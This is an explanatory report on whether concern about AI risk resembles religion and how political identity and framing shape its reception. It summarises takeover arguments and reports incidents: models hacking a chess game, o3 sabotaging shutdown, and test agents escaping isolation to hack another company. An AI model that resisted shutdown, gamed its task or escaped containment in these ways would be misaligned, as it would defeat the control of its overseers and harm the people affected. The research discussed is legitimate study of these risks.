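# Is concern about AI risk seen as religious, and how do political identity and framing affect its reception among liberals?

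## What is AI risk concern, and what do polarisation and framing mean?

AI risk concern is the worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Threats on that scale are called existential risks because they would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, and the term also refers to the community doing this work.

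The best-known expression of the concern is a one-sentence statement from 30 May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. According to the preamble, as quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers deliberately kept the statement short in the hope of opening up discussion.

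Some critics on the left and right dismiss concern about AI risk as a secular religion. Whether American liberals see it that way is a question about public opinion, and discussing it requires different terms from the debate about the technology itself.

### How AI might escape human control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to do so, and people must deploy them where they can do damage.

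80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* sets out, in steps, the usual argument for expecting all of this to happen. The organisation, which gives career advice, is an advocate on this issue. It has close ties to the movement behind much of the concern and ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

1. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI that carries out long plans. A program that can do ten minutes of a software engineer's work is mildly useful, and one that can do several months' worth is far more valuable. Such a system has a "goal" in a thin sense: assuming that it aims at some outcome helps an observer predict its behaviour, much as it helps to assume that a self-driving car is heading for its destination.

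2. Developers cannot simply write the goal they want into the system. They train it on huge amounts of text and then reinforce some outputs and discourage others, and the behaviour that results may not be what they intended. Researchers told some models only to win at chess, and the models hacked the chess program so that it declared an instant checkmate. In another experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, an agent learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

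3. Many different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A driver who wants to reach another city needs fuel first. Similarly, almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more money and computing power. Resistance to shutdown could therefore arise without hatred of humans, and without consciousness.

4. A sufficiently capable system, or a very large number of copies of a roughly human-level one, could succeed in taking power from people. Testing might give no warning, because a system with an unwanted goal may do best by behaving well until it is hard to stop.

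5. Companies might deploy such systems anyway. The profits are large, and a firm that waits may lose to a rival that does not.

Each step has its doubters. AI may remain a tool with no aims of its own, or engineers may solve the control problem as a normal part of making products that work. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast and find exactly where they disagreed. Two of the guests they compared were the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with threats, as they have after earlier technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy holds that permanent control would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now,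 but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Across the podcast, disputes about existential risk came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, while values played a larger role in disputes about AI companionship. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of voters, but the result suggests that a person can reject AI risk concern without caring any less about human survival.

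Evidence from existing systems about loss of control is suggestive and changing quickly. 80,000 Hours cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that AI agents lacked the sustained autonomy needed for loss of control. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, still said the evidence concerned particular capabilities, not the ability to cause a full loss of control.

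Concern about AI risk includes a gradual loss of control as well as a sudden takeover. In accounts of "gradual disempowerment", people hand over work, culture and government to AI bit by bit until institutions no longer serve them. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these accounts leave out politics, because they show a society moving towards disaster with hardly anyone organising against it. If he is right, the risk depends partly on how the public reacts.

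### Who raised the concern, and how it spread

In the mid-twentieth century, the computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good worried that machines might escape human control. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces the present-day movement to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Readers of his work helped form the rationalist community, a network centred on blogs such as LessWrong whose members try to reason more accurately and act on their conclusions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the ideas to an academic audience in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, but most academics regarded the subject as fringe until quite recently.

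Money came largely from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its best-known funder in this area, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has spent more than $205 million on preparing for advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, which gives more weight to the article's complaint about a closed circle of friends, colleagues and donors.

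*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats the overlapping groups as a single "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community recruits members and sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Observers often contrast it with a rival camp, usually called AI ethics, whose members prioritise the documented harms of existing systems.

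The 2023 statement spread the concern well beyond these circles. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* summarises a survey from that year in which 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In September 2026, Politico polled 2,064 American adults, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The poll came days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that drew tens of millions of views, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether concern grew, but they do show that the idea had reached far more people than the groups that started it.

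### Liberals, parties and polarisation

This report uses "liberal" in the American sense, to mean people on the centre-left and left. "The left" means the more radical wing, including socialists. Both terms refer to ideology, or how people describe their political views, while "Democrat" refers to the party they identify with or vote for. Many Democrats call themselves moderate.

A partisan gap is the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on the same survey question. Its size can depend heavily on the question, so a single result can mislead readers about how divided the parties are on AI. Politico's pollster sorted respondents by their 2024 presidential vote, a common stand-in for party. The same share of voters on the left and right, 17%, said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. But 58% of voters on the left favoured pausing AI development, compared with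 44% on the right, a gap of 14 points.

Polarisation is the movement of political groups towards opposed positions, so detecting it requires measurements from at least two points in time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals went from being three points less concerned than conservatives to seventeen points more concerned, almost entirely because concern rose among liberals.

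One possible source of such movement is elite cues, in which a party leader or other prominent figure signals to followers which side of an issue is theirs. Few people have time to study AI policy, so voters can adopt the position of a politician they trust, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, or President Trump, who rejected the idea. But politicians also follow their voters, and a gap between the parties that appears after a speech may have been growing before it.

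Political scientists call dislike of the other party affective polarisation, and distinguish it from disagreement about issues. Two voters from opposing parties may both want AI companies to slow down and still distrust each other completely. This hostility can change people's opinions without any argument about AI. For example, a Democrat who supports safety testing may turn against a safety-testing bill after learning that a Republican they dislike wrote it. A survey with questions only about AI policy will not measure this hostility.

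### Framing

Framing an issue means choosing which aspect of it to stress and which words to use. The term covers two practices that are easy to confuse.

Equivalence framing means stating the same fact in different words. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% can say there is a one in ten chance that everyone dies, or a nine in ten chance that humanity survives. Both versions give the same information, so if listeners who hear the first are more alarmed, the wording is responsible.

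In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses one aspect of an issue over another. An advocate for AI regulation might talk about extinction, or about severe harms short of it, such as an attack on the power grid. These are different claims, and one may be better supported than the other, so a listener may have good reason to find one more persuasive.

The 2023 statement was a divisive emphasis frame. When Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, 36% of those who disagreed wrote that other priorities mattered more, and many objected to the comparison with nuclear war. Another 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, though some of them wanted it monitored for other reasons. People can evidently reject the frame and still share part of the worry. Rethink Priorities therefore suggested that the word "extinction" might persuade fewer people than talk of severe harm,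 but its survey did not compare the two.

### What each research method can show

An opinion poll estimates how many people would give a particular answer to a question at a given time. The better ones choose their respondents at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys of a probability-based panel, meaning one recruited at random, with 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 and 1,330 a few months earlier. The random sampling error for samples of this size is a little under three percentage points either way. It is larger for comparisons between parties, because each party is only a fraction of the sample. With 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, a gap smaller than about seven points could be due to chance.

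Polls are a poor way to learn why people hold their views. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it, while political ideology made no detectable difference. But another trait, such as general caution, could produce both attitudes, so making people more afraid might not make them support regulation.

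A randomised survey experiment deals with that problem. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then ask everyone the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance comes from the text. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, respondents imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Each respondent considered one of three versions of the project (a control, one with safeguards or one without) and rated their support from strongly oppose to strongly support. An experiment on AI risk messages could work the same way, with a control group that reads nothing about AI. Such experiments usually measure the effect of a single reading, minutes later, on people who are paying attention and hear no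 opposing argument. The effect may fade within weeks.

MaxDiff, short for "maximum difference", ranks messages against each other. Respondents see a small set of messages, perhaps four, pick the most and least compelling, and repeat this with new sets. The simplest score subtracts the number of times people chose a message as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divides by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 200 times, with 90 votes for best and 30 for worst, scores 0.3. Forced choices separate messages that people would otherwise all rate "somewhat convincing". The scores are relative, though, so the top-ranked message may still be unconvincing.

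In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down to rate a speech or advertisement while watching it. The record shows which phrases made ratings fall and whether liberals' and conservatives' ratings diverged at those points, which is useful for editing a script. However, the groups are small and the dial records passing reactions, so the results are weak evidence about the country as a whole.

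Neither MaxDiff nor a dial test measures persuasion. A liberal who already fears superintelligence may rate a warning about it as highly compelling without changing her opinion. To show that a message changed minds, researchers need to compare people who saw it with people who did not, or at least compare the same people's answers before and after seeing it.

People who change their minds about AI risk may still not act. One reason is low salience, meaning that they rank the issue below other problems. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of all voters, and fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction likely, put AI among their top two issues. People's everyday behaviour can also differ from their opinions. Quinnipiac University's *The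 Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more as their views of it worsened. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

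## How closely does AI risk concern resemble religious belief, and does that count against it?

The religion comparison is the claim that AI risk concern resembles a religion, or is one. Politicians and executives tend to use it as an insult. Scholars of religion developed it earlier and in much more detail, starting with people who were eager for superintelligent machines to arrive.

### The comparison as scholars make it

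Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, came to the subject more or less by luck. In the Hunger for Wholeness podcast interview *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, he says he planned a dissertation on religion, science and art. He picked robotics as the science because he thought robots were cool, then found roboticists writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead.

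Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would improve exponentially until they far outstripped human minds, and that people would keep up by "uploading", or copying their minds into machines. They expected uploaded people to live forever, bring back the dead as simulations, and eventually spread across the universe, turning its matter into one enormous computer.

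Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found the same elements in these predictions and in early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, alienation comes from having a brain that learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. The new world is virtual and the purified body is software. In their account, evolution rather than God guarantees that all this will happen. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, also include dualism in their definition of apocalypticism, meaning a division of the universe into mind and body, or software and hardware.

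This definition fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, but it fits someone who signs a petition against superintelligence badly, since that person is trying to keep the old world. In the podcast, Geraci describes the apocalyptic story as a deeply hopeful one. The two groups share some history. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to be called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and "Singularity" is Kurzweil's word for the moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours. But a definition based on the enthusiasts can't simply be applied to the people they alarmed.

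In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) also leaves open whether the predictions are true and focuses on how religious ideas steer funding and public discussion. He uses Japan as a contrast. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers offered flowers. Shinto finds spiritual power in made objects as well as natural ones, and Geraci connects this to how easily Japanese people welcome robots into public life. People can evidently tell quite different stories about the same machine, so the story they tell is poor evidence about what the machine will do.

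Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, extended the comparison from hope to fear. She observed a British conference of transhumanists, who want technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and read discussions on the rationalist forum LessWrong. The conference speakers looked forward to the end of suffering and death, while some LessWrong users dreaded what a superintelligence might do. Singler argues that both the hope and the dread stem from anxiety. She also considers both groups prophetic, because each judges how people live now and calls on them to act before it is too late. In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, she calls her position "methodologically agnostic", meaning that she studies what people believe about gods and machines without ruling on whether they are right.

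Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, makes the broadest version of the comparison in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He argues that the culture of the technology industry as a whole keeps recycling religious patterns because humans evolved them to deal with anxiety about death and the future. His best example is Way of the Future, a church that former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authorities for the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski wanted this AI to arrive. He closed the church in 2021 and announced a relaunch in 2023.

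Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, uses the comparison with religion as a direct criticism of concern about AI risk. It lists six stages that most apocalyptic stories go through and matches each with a belief about AI.

| Stage | Religious story | Thelot's AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is corrupt or broken | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
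| Prophecy | A warning tells listeners to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine or social collapse | Job losses and upheaval |
| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is at stake | A superintelligence without human values could end humanity |
| Intervention | A divine figure saves or judges humanity | A researcher works out how to give AI the right values |
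| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom on earth | Abundance, life on other planets and digital immortality |

The match is weaker than it looks because the six stages don't all come from the same people. The prophecy and the utopia come mainly from enthusiasts, while the existential risk comes mainly from people who want the enthusiasts to slow down. Some people do believe all six, but a parent who fears losing control of AI and doesn't want to upload their mind to a computer believes perhaps two. The stages are also very general. Thelot's example of a secular "intervention" is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit planets, so a story can fit most of these stages and still describe a real danger.

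### A godlike being

Superintelligence does sound like God, and in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan finds a precedent for it in the late Middle Ages. Islamic and Christian theologians, including William of Ockham, did not want to limit God's freedom, so they ended up imagining an agent that could do anything to matter or minds, with no guarantee that it would be good by human standards. They also distinguished the ways God has acted from the much wider range of ways God could act. Moynihan compares this to AI researchers' distinction between "aligned" systems, which share human interests, and "unaligned" ones.

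Singler told Farsight that popular Western religion often reduces God to a short list of attributes: all-knowing, all-powerful and perhaps all-good. A machine that keeps getting smarter and collecting more data easily fits that list. It would be much harder to match to a Hindu goddess such as Durga, who has a specific character. If Singler is right, some of the resemblance exists because the list is so short.

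The parallel fails because the argument for AI risk doesn't require a being that knows everything. In the previous section's account, very many copies of a roughly human-level system could be enough to take power from people. AI systems also run on chips and electricity, and engineers can examine them, copy them and, for now, switch them off.

AI risk concern differs most clearly from religion in its lack of worship. People worried about AI risk don't pray to superintelligence or ask it for favours, and many want laws to stop anyone from building it. Fear alone doesn't make a belief secular, since religions have demons as well as gods, and Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers risked summoning a demon. But AI safety researchers respond to the danger by running experiments on models and lobbying for regulation, not by performing rites.

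Roko's Basilisk, named for the LessWrong user who proposed it, comes closest to an exception. In this scenario, a future superintelligence might want to exist as early as possible so that it can do more good. To give people a reason to hurry, it would torment anyone who had heard of it and failed to help build it. This is a hell for people who hear the message and ignore it. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned the topic, saying that it had caused some readers psychological damage. Epstein treats the Basilisk as a larger and more influential belief community than Levandowski's church. That seems exaggerated, since he concedes that many people who discuss such scenarios may not be serious, and Yudkowsky suppressed the supposed doctrine. The Basilisk also demands that people build superintelligence, which is the opposite of what people concerned about AI risk ask for.

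### An imminent end

The parallel is stronger on timing. Doomsday preachers and people worried about AI both often say that the decisive moment will come within their listeners' lifetimes, and predictions about AI have a history of missing their dates. James Lighthill's 1973 report to the British government described widespread disappointment among researchers who had entered the field with high hopes around 1950 or 1960. Japan spent about $850 million on its Fifth Generation computer project, which fizzled out in 1992. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a millenarian project, one that awaits a total transformation of the world, because machines equal to humans always seem to lie in the future.

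That description has quickly become outdated. At a British debate with Singler, Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford who worked on AI in the House of Lords, said that the pace of progress had surprised even the companies, which kept revising their dates for human-level AI. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reports his view that politicians had failed to take warnings seriously for a decade. The companies' forecasts differ from a prophecy whose date is repeatedly postponed, because the companies have found their own forecasts too slow.

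A more useful test is whether anything could show the belief to be wrong. The symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced grew out of a conference on the lawn of the Panacea Society, an apocalyptic community founded in Bedford, England, in 1919. Its members believed that a sealed box of prophecies held the secret of eternal peace, and they campaigned for England's bishops to come and open it. The bishops never came and the box is still shut, so no one has been able to check its contents against the belief.

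Much of the case for AI risk is easier to check. It includes the predictions that some systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend and that some will resist shutdown. Researchers have looked for both and found examples, as the previous section described. If a decade of increasingly capable systems had shown neither behavior, the case would be weaker.

The prediction of extinction is harder to test. If it came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, and each year of survival is compatible with disaster the next. People who predict extinction also argue that a dangerous system may behave well in tests until it is hard to stop, which lets them explain away a clean result. Critics are right to press this weakness. Researchers can partly address it by checking whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is monitoring it. But nobody can yet check forecasts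 of an AI catastrophe against outcomes, as researchers have done in climate science, another field that issues alarming forecasts. Of 17 early climate-model projections they assessed, all predicted warming, and 10 matched the observed rate.

Willingness to revise a predicted date is weaker evidence than it may seem that AI risk concern differs from religious belief, because religious believers also react to failed predictions. The Millerites, an American Christian movement that expected Christ's return in 1844, split after he failed to appear, and parts of the movement collapsed. A habit of changing one's confidence as results come in, including downwards, would set AI risk concern apart, but individuals vary a great deal in how much they do this.

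### Salvation or doom

Public talk about AI swings between paradise and annihilation, and Singler thinks it is worth asking why people keep choosing those two extremes. Isbrücker (2024), in *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, worries that focusing on them may obscure the larger facts. Some people concerned about AI risk clearly have both extremes in mind. Moynihan finds that some of them hope a superintelligence with the right values would settle humanity's disagreements and help fill the universe with conscious life. He compares this hope to the Christian expectation of a thousand years of happiness on earth.

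The dispute over how fast to develop AI also has old precedents. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly. The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit thought they could become divine by throwing off moral restraint. Moynihan likens them to today's accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, believed that technological civilisation was building a planetary mind and that completing it required the "evacuation" of the old mankind. In these cases the people eager for change look at least as religious as the cautious, which is a problem for anyone who applies the religion comparison only to the cautious.

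Moynihan's main objection is that extinction brings no moral resolution, unlike a religious apocalypse, in which God punishes the wicked, rewards the righteous and explains why people suffered. Extinction kills the researcher who gave the warning along with the executive who ignored it, and leaves nobody in the universe to care. Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, regards the idea as distinctly modern for this reason.

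Thelot holds that in both the religious story and the AI story, the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise to arrive. This fairly describes some religious texts and the AI enthusiasts who accept upheaval as necessary for abundance, but not the people who want to prevent the cataclysm. The 2023 extinction statement calls for governments to reduce a risk, as they would with pandemics, and doesn't promise a paradise afterwards.

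### A knowing minority

Many apocalyptic movements consist of a few people who believe they know what is coming and a majority who will not listen. AI safety looked much like this for years, and its social life can still be compared to theirs. *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists pledges, tithing, special diets, mass gatherings and key texts that members discuss in small groups. The best-known pledge in effective altruism commits people to give away at least a tenth of their income until they retire.

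Readers of the post objected that all organised communities, including political parties and environmental groups, have gatherings and favourite books. One added that the people most interested in AI tended to be the least interested in tithing and diets. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 84.2% of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views. A scholar who defines religion by what it does for people, such as supplying meaning and belonging, may still count the community as religious, but that definition would also include many football clubs.

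The more serious charge is that members believe because other members do. One reader of Briggs's post said that when he asked people in effective altruism why AI was such a large risk, one of the first reasons they gave was that many smart people were worried. That is only one person's experience, and most people also rely on experts for their belief that the earth orbits the sun. Deference becomes a problem when the trusted experts are deferring to one another.

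*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that participants who had never heard of certain terms from AI safety research were notably less worried about catastrophe. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the field's name for the previous section's point about shared intermediate steps. The paper suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who can define "the Rapture" are probably also more likely to expect it. Experts who find an AI catastrophe plausible likewise have more reason to read about it, so the correlation can't show whether the reading persuaded them.

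Concern about AI risk is no longer confined to a small minority. Some of the most cited living computer scientists signed the 2023 statement, and surveys find that a majority of Americans take the danger seriously. "A few initiates" is therefore a poor description of the people who hold this belief, although its popularity doesn't make it true.

### Does a religious origin discredit a belief?

Suppose the critics are right that people in Christian societies reach for stories about judgement and the end of the world because they grew up with them. Two German philosophers argued over a similar case after the Second World War, and Moynihan bases his position on their dispute.

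Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was a secularized form of the Christian expectation of the end times. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that Löwith had the history wrong. In Blumenberg's account, the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, and people gradually came to see history as something they made through discoveries and inventions. Christianity had also taught them to expect an answer to where history was heading. When they lost faith in the Christian answer, they used the idea of progress to replace it, sometimes with utopian and destructive results. Blumenberg blamed those excesses mostly on Christianity for having promised too much.

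Moynihan thinks that existential risk may be filling the same vacancy. He sees the theological echoes as a reason to be careful about how people frame the danger, but denies that they show the danger is unreal. Moynihan is a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is not a neutral party. However, he admits that the conclusion of his own book probably stretched a sensible idea to meet an essentially religious need.

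His reasoning holds up. The origin of a belief matters a great deal only when there is no separate evidence to examine. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and his theory looked suspiciously like Genesis. Evidence settled the matter in the 1960s, when two radio astronomers came across unexplained noise in their antenna that turned out to be radiation left over from the beginning of the universe. Croft applied the same principle to AI in his debate with Singler. He accepted that religious language colours the warnings but said that the risks still deserved far more attention. Singler may be close to him on this point, since The Korea Daily reports her view that the issue is how people describe the dangers of AI, not whether AI is dangerous.

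### The track record of doom

A better argument against AI risk concern is based on how often similar beliefs have been right, rather than on where this one came from. It uses a reference class, a group of similar cases whose success rate serves as a first estimate for a new one. For example, someone estimating a new restaurant's chance of surviving its first year can start with the share of new restaurants that do.

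Briggs thinks that most arguments for spending large sums on AI safety have the same form as a man's claim that God is coming to earth, maybe in 200 years and maybe in 20. If people are ready, the man says, there will be heaven on earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. If they are not, everyone will die or worse. Humanity has heard many such claims and all of them have been wrong so far, so Briggs gives them almost no weight. He wouldn't give much weight to surveys of experts from the community making the claim either, because trusting insiders in the earlier cases would have misled people. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world and concludes that AI warnings should matter less to policymakers than to students of ancient anxieties.

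The argument's strength is that it doesn't require anyone to find a flaw in the case for AI risk. Clever people have argued persuasively for false conclusions throughout history, and a listener who can't spot the error is often wise to remain unconvinced. Briggs drew a milder conclusion than Thelot. He said he was not trying to talk people out of working on AI risk, and later added that doubts about messianic claims should not turn into complacency about AI.

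One reader replied to his post by proposing a different reference class, warnings of enormous and unprecedented change. A physicist in 1942 could have warned that atomic weapons were coming, and a doctor in January 2020 that a new disease might kill millions. In 1519, an Aztec ruler might have dismissed reports of strangers in giant boats because some priests took them for a returning god and those priests had often been wrong, but he would still have lost his empire. These cases show that "nothing like this has happened before" is not a safe argument. None of them ended in extinction, though, and they don't show how often such warnings come true, because the reader chose them with hindsight and left out the warnings that came to nothing.

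Another reader changed the facts of Briggs's story. In this version, praying to the approaching god visibly works, the prayers grow more effective every year, and companies have already made billions of dollars from industrialised prayer. A sensible person would then start to take the man seriously. AI systems exist, and anyone can watch them improve. That doesn't show that they will escape human control, but it does distinguish AI from beings for which there was never any evidence.

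The tally of failures is also flawed because nobody would be here to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every past one was bound to look false today. A perfect record of failure is therefore weaker evidence about extinction than about an event people would have survived and noticed, such as the return of a messiah. The record is still informative about smaller catastrophes, because they leave survivors who can count them.

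### What resemblance does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows exactly what the resemblance can and can't do. In odds form it reads:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the warning is genuine ÷ chance of the evidence if it is a false alarm)

A genuine warning here means a warning of a disaster that would happen if nobody acted. The evidence is that the warning sounds religious. All numbers below are illustrative.

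Suppose someone thinks a warning has a 10% chance of being genuine, or odds of 1 to 9, and then notices that it sounds religious. If 80% of false alarms sound religious and only 40% of genuine warnings do, the fraction in brackets is 0.5. Her odds fall to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%, though the result depends on the percentages assumed.

| Genuine warnings that sound religious | False alarms that sound religious | Fraction | Probability afterwards |
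|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |
| 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 8% | 80% | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14.3% |

Resemblance to religion makes AI risk less likely to be real only if false alarms sound religious more often than genuine warnings do. Knowing that most false prophecies sound religious is therefore not enough, because we also need to know how often genuine warnings do. Genuine warnings about AI probably would sound religious, since a warning that machines could wipe out humanity has to mention something very powerful, an end to human life and a small number of people who noticed early. These features therefore barely help to distinguish true warnings from false ones.

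The track record belongs in the formula's starting odds. Someone who agrees with Briggs might begin at 1 in 200, or odds of 1 to 199. She can't then lower the odds again because the warning sounds religious, since she already used that fact to choose them. She must also consider the other evidence. If what researchers have observed in AI systems is 20 times as likely if the warning is genuine as if it isn't, her odds rise to 20 to 199, a probability of about 9%. If it is only twice as likely, she ends up at about 1%. Disagreements about AI risk are mostly about the size of that multiplier, and comparisons with the Book of Revelation don't help to estimate it.

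Even a few per cent would be a high probability for the end of humanity; most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. When the probability gets small enough, though, this reasoning turns into Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of God's existence justifies belief because the reward is infinite. An advocate who defends AI safety by multiplying a one-in-a-billion chance by trillions of future lives is making a theological argument, even if she doesn't believe in God.

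The formula also suggests being suspicious of resemblances that a genuine warning could do without, such as an exact date, a leader whom nobody in the group may contradict, or the promise of a perfect world afterwards. That promise is the religious inheritance that worries Moynihan most, because almost any rash act can seem worth the gamble to people who think a flawless and permanent future is within reach. He would rather they tried to make the world survivable than tried to solve all its problems once and for all.

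## Who calls AI risk concern a religion?

Few people who call AI risk concern a religion make the argument about probabilities that might justify the charge. They use the word to explain other people's beliefs, and they disagree about who the believers are. Some critics on the left include the investors most eager for advanced AI, while those investors mean the people trying to slow it down.

### The TESCREAL thesis

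The most detailed left-wing version comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping belief systems that they say drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. The definitions below mostly follow Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which attacks the idea but explains its parts clearly.

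| Belief system | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should enhance human bodies and minds and greatly lengthen life |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and become, or create, new kinds of "posthuman" mind |
| Singularitarianism | Humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and reach truer beliefs |
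| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper in which Gebru and Torres make their case. They trace all seven belief systems through transhumanism to the eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They find the old eugenicists' prejudices and a similar preoccupation with IQ in today's community. They also argue that the seven share an eschatology, a set of beliefs about the end of the world and the fate of humanity, in which AGI brings either utopia or doom. Finally, they point to the movement's money and influence. The wealthy people they connect with it include Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, but also Peter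 Thiel and Marc Andreessen, two investors who have themselves attacked AI risk concern in religious terms.

On this account, fear of AI and enthusiasm for it are "two sides of the same coin". In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres described a faith that promises immortality, an end to suffering and a heaven that people build in space. People who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. Torres regards the quarrel between those who want to stop AI and those who want to speed it up as a "clash of eschatologies". In Torres's view, both sides hope to colonise the universe and disagree mainly about when society will be ready for superintelligence.

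Much of Torres's evidence comes from what people in the movement have said. Torres's Truthdig essay *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* quotes a podcast in which Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would accept the sacrifice of humanity if it were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, though he added that people don't face that choice now. In another Truthdig essay, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres argues that people like Yudkowsky fear extinction mainly because humanity would lose a vast future in space. That would explain why Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war to stop a dangerous AI, since some people would probably survive the war and could rebuild.

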